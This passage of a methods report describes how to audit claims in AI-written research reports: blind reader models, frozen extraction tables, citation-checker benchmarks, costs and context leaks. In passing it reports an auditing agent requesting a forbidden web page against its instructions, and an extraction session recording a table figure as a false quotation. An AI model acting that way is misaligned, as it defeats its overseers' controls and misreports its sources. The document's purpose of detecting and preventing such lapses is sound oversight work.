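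For 65 datasets, Swelam and colleagues could not establish whether the test data were independent of the training data, so they labelled these datasets "unclear" instead of passing them. Their protocol prohibited the drafting agent from filling gaps from prior knowledge, a sensible rule because a model may remember a famous dataset. They also treated fluent but unsupported accounts as defects.

### Freezing the claims before the verdicts

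In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, checking whether the tests behind each claim were large enough to support it. Singh collected the claims before calculating any verdicts, because an auditor who knows which claims will fail may record their details differently.

One agent session searched a fixed set of sources and recorded the wording of each claim, the size of the test and other details. A fresh session then repeated the work from the written protocol. Singh had originally planned to do the two extractions on different days, but reasoned that a delay is meant to help people forget the first extraction, which a fresh session doesn't remember anyway. He withheld the earlier session's file, but the new session could still have recovered it from the project's version history, so he told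 it not to.

Both sessions covered 11 of the sources. For all 11, they agreed on whether the source had released results for individual test questions and whether it reported a statistical test or a margin of error. Another two sources appeared only in the earlier extraction, and 12 only in the later one. The numerical entries matched word for word only 11% of the time, because one session tended to copy every result in a table while the other took only the result attached to the quoted claim. When Singh reread the tables, he found no conflict between the figures.

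Singh gives no reliability coefficient because two sessions of the same model share tendencies, so their readings are not independent. He also concedes that he did not record the prompts or the exact model, so nobody can rerun the extraction, and that no second person checked a sample.

One entry in the frozen table was a false quotation. The source gave a recovery rate of 98.6% in a table cell, and the extraction had rewritten it as a sentence and recorded it as a quotation. Singh discovered this only after calculating the first verdicts and dropped the claim, leaving 16 of the original 17. A program that searched the source for the quoted words would have caught the error immediately. Żatuchin's audit had a similar check, accepting a record only if the names in it appeared letter for letter in the answer.

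Freezing the table made later changes visible. The number of claims whose test was too small went from 1 to 5, then to 4 and back to 1, as Singh revised how he applied the rules. Dated amendments record the reasons for the changes and whether he had already seen the results. The rules did not settle whether two claims belonged in the audit. He kept both because removing them would have made his finding look stronger.

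### Checkers that see the claim and the source together

Citation checkers usually don't read the source separately from the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to web pages. A program extracted each claim and its link, then fetched the page. A judge model received the claim and the page together and decided whether the page supported the claim.

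For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the judge found support for only 39–77% of the claims. These percentages don't measure the judge's accuracy. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the claims judged unsupported may be ones the citation was never meant to support.

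In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their checker by comparing its verdicts with expert labels. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Claims per call | Part of the source shown | F1 | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 87.25 | $12.84 |
| Up to 10 | All | 90.91 | $3.65 |
| Up to 20 | All | 91.61 | $3.46 |
| Up to 10 | Relevant passages | 83.10 | $0.95 |
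| Up to 20 | Relevant passages | 87.25 | $0.95 |

They adopted the last setting because it was cheap. An F1 of 87 is good enough to find weak citations in a long report, but it still leaves many wrong verdicts.

These checkers need the source because they decide whether it supports the claim, but a verdict of "supported" doesn't show how the checker interpreted the claim. Neither study tested whether a separate blind reading would have improved the verdicts.

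### The 38% example, step by step

The three audits suggest a procedure for cases where the exact reading matters. The steps below apply it to the report on the failed runs, whose draft figure is 38%.

1. The auditor writes an open question: "What, if anything, does the report say about the share of runs that failed?" The words "if anything" let the reader answer that it gives no share.
2. A reader model receives the report and the question in a fresh context, with no tools.
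3. The reader answers "about a third" and quotes "roughly a third of runs failed". A program confirms that the report contains those words and stores the answer where the reader cannot change it.
4. In another fresh context, a model receives the log and the definition of a failed run, but not the report. It counts 41 failures in 108 runs. If the log has a regular format, ordinary code can do the counting.
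5. A program compares the two answers by a rule that the auditor wrote before either reading. Suppose the rule lets approximate wording differ from the source by up to 3 percentage points. A third of 108 is 36, so the difference is 5/108, or 4.6 points, and the program records a mismatch.
6. The auditor brings out the draft figure. The 38% agrees with the log but not with what the report says, so the draft audit was wrong to state that the report gives 38%.
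7. The auditor corrects the statement and logs the old wording, the new wording, the date, the reason and which results were already known.

The rule in step 5 has to be written early because it determines the outcome. The gap was 4.6 points, so "roughly a third" would have passed with a tolerance of 5 points. Someone who has already seen the gap can get either result by choosing the tolerance.

A numerical rule won't work for a sentence such as "failures were common", so a person or another model has to compare the two stored answers. Those answers still show whether a disagreement is about what is written in the report, what is recorded in the log, or whether the two are close enough.

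### Leaks through files, tools and questions

Steps 2 and 4 work only if the readers receive nothing else, but a new agent session seldom starts empty. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a study in which agents wrote the weights of neural networks from a specification, lists what 30 new sessions received besides the task: the agent software's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and installed skills, the working folder, the date and an index of the project's saved memory. The index had 14 one-line entries, none of which named the task. In the failed-runs project, one such entry could easily be "failure rate confirmed at 38%".

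The software in that study did not block Python, which the agents could have used to break the rules. The evidence that they complied is their saved programs and session logs, which showed that no session had read another file or searched. Checking logs can detect a leak, but only after it has happened.

An auditing agent with search tools may try to look up the answers even when its instructions forbid it. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), agents matched passages of classical texts with their translations. One auditing agent, working on a Buddhist text, guessed the address of a page that would have shown the original and the English line by line, and requested it against its instructions. The page did not exist, so the agent learned nothing. The study's main run, with 452 agent sessions and their audits, logged only two web searches, so such attempts may be rare.

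The reader of the report doesn't need a search tool or access to other files, so the auditor can remove both. A reader that has to fetch its source from the web is harder to isolate, but the auditor can restrict it to approved addresses, keep a copy of every page it receives, and check the logs before accepting its answer.

Conversation history can also leak through the instructions a main agent writes when it launches the readers. If the main agent has seen the draft figure, it may hint at it, for example by asking the readers to "confirm" the failure rate. Having ordinary code fill in a fixed instruction template avoids this.

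A person who knows the answer can also give it away in the question. "What exact percentage of runs failed?" implies that the report contains an exact percentage, even without mentioning 38, and pushes the reader to turn "a third" into one. It is better for somebody who has not seen the draft figures to write the questions from a list of topics. The auditor can also include some questions about quantities that the report never mentions, because a reader that supplies values for those is guessing or relying on memory.

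The same problem can arise when someone settles a dispute. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep track of which decision currently applies, agents audited the reference answers. One of the three roles that ruled on suspected errors traced the reference itself. The audit confirmed no errors, but the paper treats zero as only a lower limit on the actual number of errors.

### Missing context and extra calls

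Blinding can also remove context the reader needs. Han and colleagues give the example of a report that says certain solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45%, cites a source, and continues: "This dramatic increase is due to the layering of different semiconductor materials." A reader who sees only the second sentence can't tell what increased, and a checker can't tell which source to open. Their system has a model identify the earlier sentences that each claim depends on, then checks the claim against the sources cited there.

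For the reading question, the simplest solution is to supply the whole report. This doesn't weaken the blinding, because the question is about the report's contents. If a table on another page gives 41 failures in 108 runs, the reader should quote both the table and "roughly a third". When the report is too long, the auditor can supply an excerpt and the definitions it relies on, both copied word for word. A summary by someone who knows the draft figure could leak information about it.

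The procedure needs at least two model calls per claim, or three with a second reader of the report, while a citation checker needs one. At Han and colleagues' price for checking claims one at a time, 200 claims would cost about $2.57 with one call each and $7.70 with three. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the calls that read only the report don't process a long source.

Grouping several items into one call saves more than cutting steps. In Han and colleagues' test, checking up to 20 claims about the same source in one call reduced the cost by 73%, with no loss of accuracy. An auditor can also group reading questions, as long as no question reveals the answer to another. The reading question and the support question for the same claim need separate calls.

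Resolving disagreements may cost more than the calls. In Żatuchin's audit, two thirds of the answers went to the third role, and a person would have needed a long time to review all 400. Rules for trivial differences, such as two names for the same company, can reduce the number of answers to review. An auditor can also reserve the full procedure for figures that would change a decision if they were wrong, and use an ordinary citation checker for the rest.
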